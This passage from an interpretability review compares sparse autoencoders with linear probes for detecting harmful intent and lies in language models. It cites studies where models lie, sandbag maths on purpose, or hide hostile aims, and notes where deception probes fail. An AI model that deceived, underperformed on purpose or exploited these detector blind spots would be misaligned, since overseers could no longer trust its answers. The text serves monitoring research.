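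One could test this prediction directly by training two SAEs on the same model's activations, one using tasks with the default assistant and the other using the same tasks under many personas. If the prediction is right, topic latents in the second SAE should contain less of the preference vector's direction, especially for topics on which the personas disagree. If there is no difference, either the prediction is wrong or the personas did not vary the evaluation enough.

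### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the comparison that did most to lower expectations of SAEs. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks. Others appeared inside an innocent task, such as counting the words in the request, and so were labelled harmless. They used another 3,850 prompts, with different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks, to test how well the detectors generalised.

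Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. They had expected the opposite, since a probe on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

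Absorption could explain much of this. If different specific latents indicate harmful intent for different sorts of harm, no single latent will detect all of them. Twenty latents chosen on the training prompts could cover the sorts of harm found there and miss others. But Smith and colleagues did not measure absorption, and they list several other explanations. The SAE might lack important directions, or the probe on latents might rely on accidental patterns. "Harmful intent" might also not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.

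Absorption does not explain one of their results. A linear probe trained on the SAE's complete reconstruction did 0.048 worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Absorption leaves the reconstruction intact, so this loss must come from something the SAE left out or distorted.

The SAEs did help reveal a difference between the datasets. A latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

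*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from many more datasets. SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. According to Smith and colleagues, these probes did better on simple datasets where one latent closely matched the concept. This would be expected if SAEs isolate narrow properties more easily than broad verdicts.

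Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and similar training and test data, which could make SAEs look worse than they would in practice. The objection doesn't fit the DeepMind study well, because its latents did worst on unfamiliar data.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a better reply. It argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers already had in mind, while SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. Sorting features by kind involves both tasks. An SAE could suggest that a model has a verdict no one expected, as it suggested the question marks. But checking that a latent captures the whole verdict involves a known concept, so the negative results apply to that step.

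### Detecting lies

The evidence on deception is similar, except that linear probes have clearer weaknesses. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) induced models to lie in a game where lying helped them win. Latents automatically labelled as related to deception rarely fired during the lies, and steering with more than 100 of them failed to prevent lying. In a separate test about insider trading, the overall pattern of unlabelled latents separated deceptive from compliant answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results are consistent with other latents carrying the relevant state, but also with the simpler explanation that the "deception" latents respond to texts about deception and are unrelated to the model's own lies.

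In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training the same probes on the activations of Gemma-2-27B and on the code of an SAE with 131,072 latents at the same layer. The training data contained 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the tests used four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROC for a standard linear probe, then for a probe that was trained on half of the test set and that used the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive.

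| Lie | Transfer, activations | Transfer, SAE | Same test set, activations | Same test set, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes on the SAE's latents do about as well as probes on the activations in every column. This means little in the transfer columns, where neither probe works well. The other columns are better evidence that the SAE's code keeps most of the information. However, these probes could combine all the latents, so they could succeed even if no single latent represented deception.

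The low transfer scores are also a reason to doubt that deception is a single kind of state. When models denied having hazardous knowledge, the probes did worse than chance, so they tended to score the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues think the model represents these lies in the opposite way to plain fabrications.

Other probes do much better. The probes in *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) distinguished deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy in some models, but performed only at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes only on statements that contradicted the context, and these probes also detected politically motivated falsehoods, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. They failed on a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose, with an AUROC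 of 0.63.

A detector can score well by detecting a different state from the one it is meant to find. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated lies that a model told on instruction from those it told spontaneously. Its detectors scored 0.90–1.00 on the instructed lies but only 0.53–0.72 on the spontaneous ones. They may have learned to detect the instruction to deceive, or a role that the instruction produced. More than 90% of the deceptive answers followed an instruction, so the overall score would not have revealed the weak performance on spontaneous lies.

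*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B that behave with equal hostility. The "liar" hides its hostile aims, while the "fanatic" regards them as right. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent scored the fanatic much like an honest model. That score may be correct, because the fanatic may not be deceiving anyone. Its hostility would then be an evaluative state, and a probe for deception would be the wrong test for it.

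Linear probes are therefore better than individual latents at detecting harm and deception, but they don't avoid the mixing problem, because a probe can use any difference between the examples a researcher chooses.

### Sorting groups, directions and subspaces by role

If single latents are unsuitable, one could sort groups of latents by what happens when they are removed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to their activity. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

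They then ablated latents that ranked highly on both lists. Removing 16 of them changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers ranked the latents on half of the data and tested them on the rest, the difference was smaller. Removing the shared latents changed 12% of the answers, and removing the probe-only latents changed 8.5%.

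This is a better basis for sorting than a label because it shows that the shared latents affect the answer, but it doesn't show that they represent truth. Removing 16 of them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so they might only make the word "True" more likely. Asking whether each statement is false would help distinguish these possibilities, much as the added question about harm separated harmfulness from refusal.

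Researchers also choose the group's size. The effect grew until the group had about 96 latents and then declined, because lower-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way. A researcher who started with a large group could miss a role that a smaller group has. If a wider SAE spread the same role over more latents, the best size would presumably change.

Researchers can look for a direction without choosing a dictionary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction for refusal in each of 13 chat models. But a direction computed from averages depends on which examples the researcher compares. In the invented example, subtracting the average for harmless requests on other topics from the average for weapon-building requests gives the topic's direction plus the verdict's, the same mixture as in the absorbing latent.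 Averaging over many sorts of harm weakens the topics, and comparing harmful with harmless requests on the same topic removes most of what they share, but in each case the researcher has decided how general the verdict should be.

A direction computed by comparing two conditions can easily include something other than the intended difference, as in Bianco and Shiller's *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026). They asked Gemma-2-9B to choose between numbers in a game where a choice could bring pain or pleasure, and computed a direction for the difference between pain and pleasure. Adding it to the activations shifted the model's preference between options 2 and 3. But pleasure always came with option 2 and pain with option 3, so the direction may partly represent the option instead of how good or bad it is. Swapping which option brings pain and which brings pleasure would be a simple check.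 The words in the prompts also separated pain from pleasure fairly well without the model.

Researchers can also sort a whole subspace, which allows a role to occupy several directions. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe for deception, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. These directions shouldn't be counted as separate kinds of deception, or even as separate functional units, because a later probe may pick up a weak correlate of deception that the model never uses. Researchers should therefore use interventions to determine which directions belong in the subspace, and they have to decide how large an effect a direction must have to be included.

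None of these methods lets researchers determine the granularity from the model alone, but they may not need to do so to sort features by kind. They could vary the number of latents, the examples used to find a direction or the dimension of a subspace, and check whether the feature's role stays the same. If a verdict of harm passes the same tests with 16 latents, with 54 and as a single direction, its kind doesn't depend on the choice of granularity, even though its size does. If it looks like a verdict at one size and a topic at another, the label describes the researcher's grouping.
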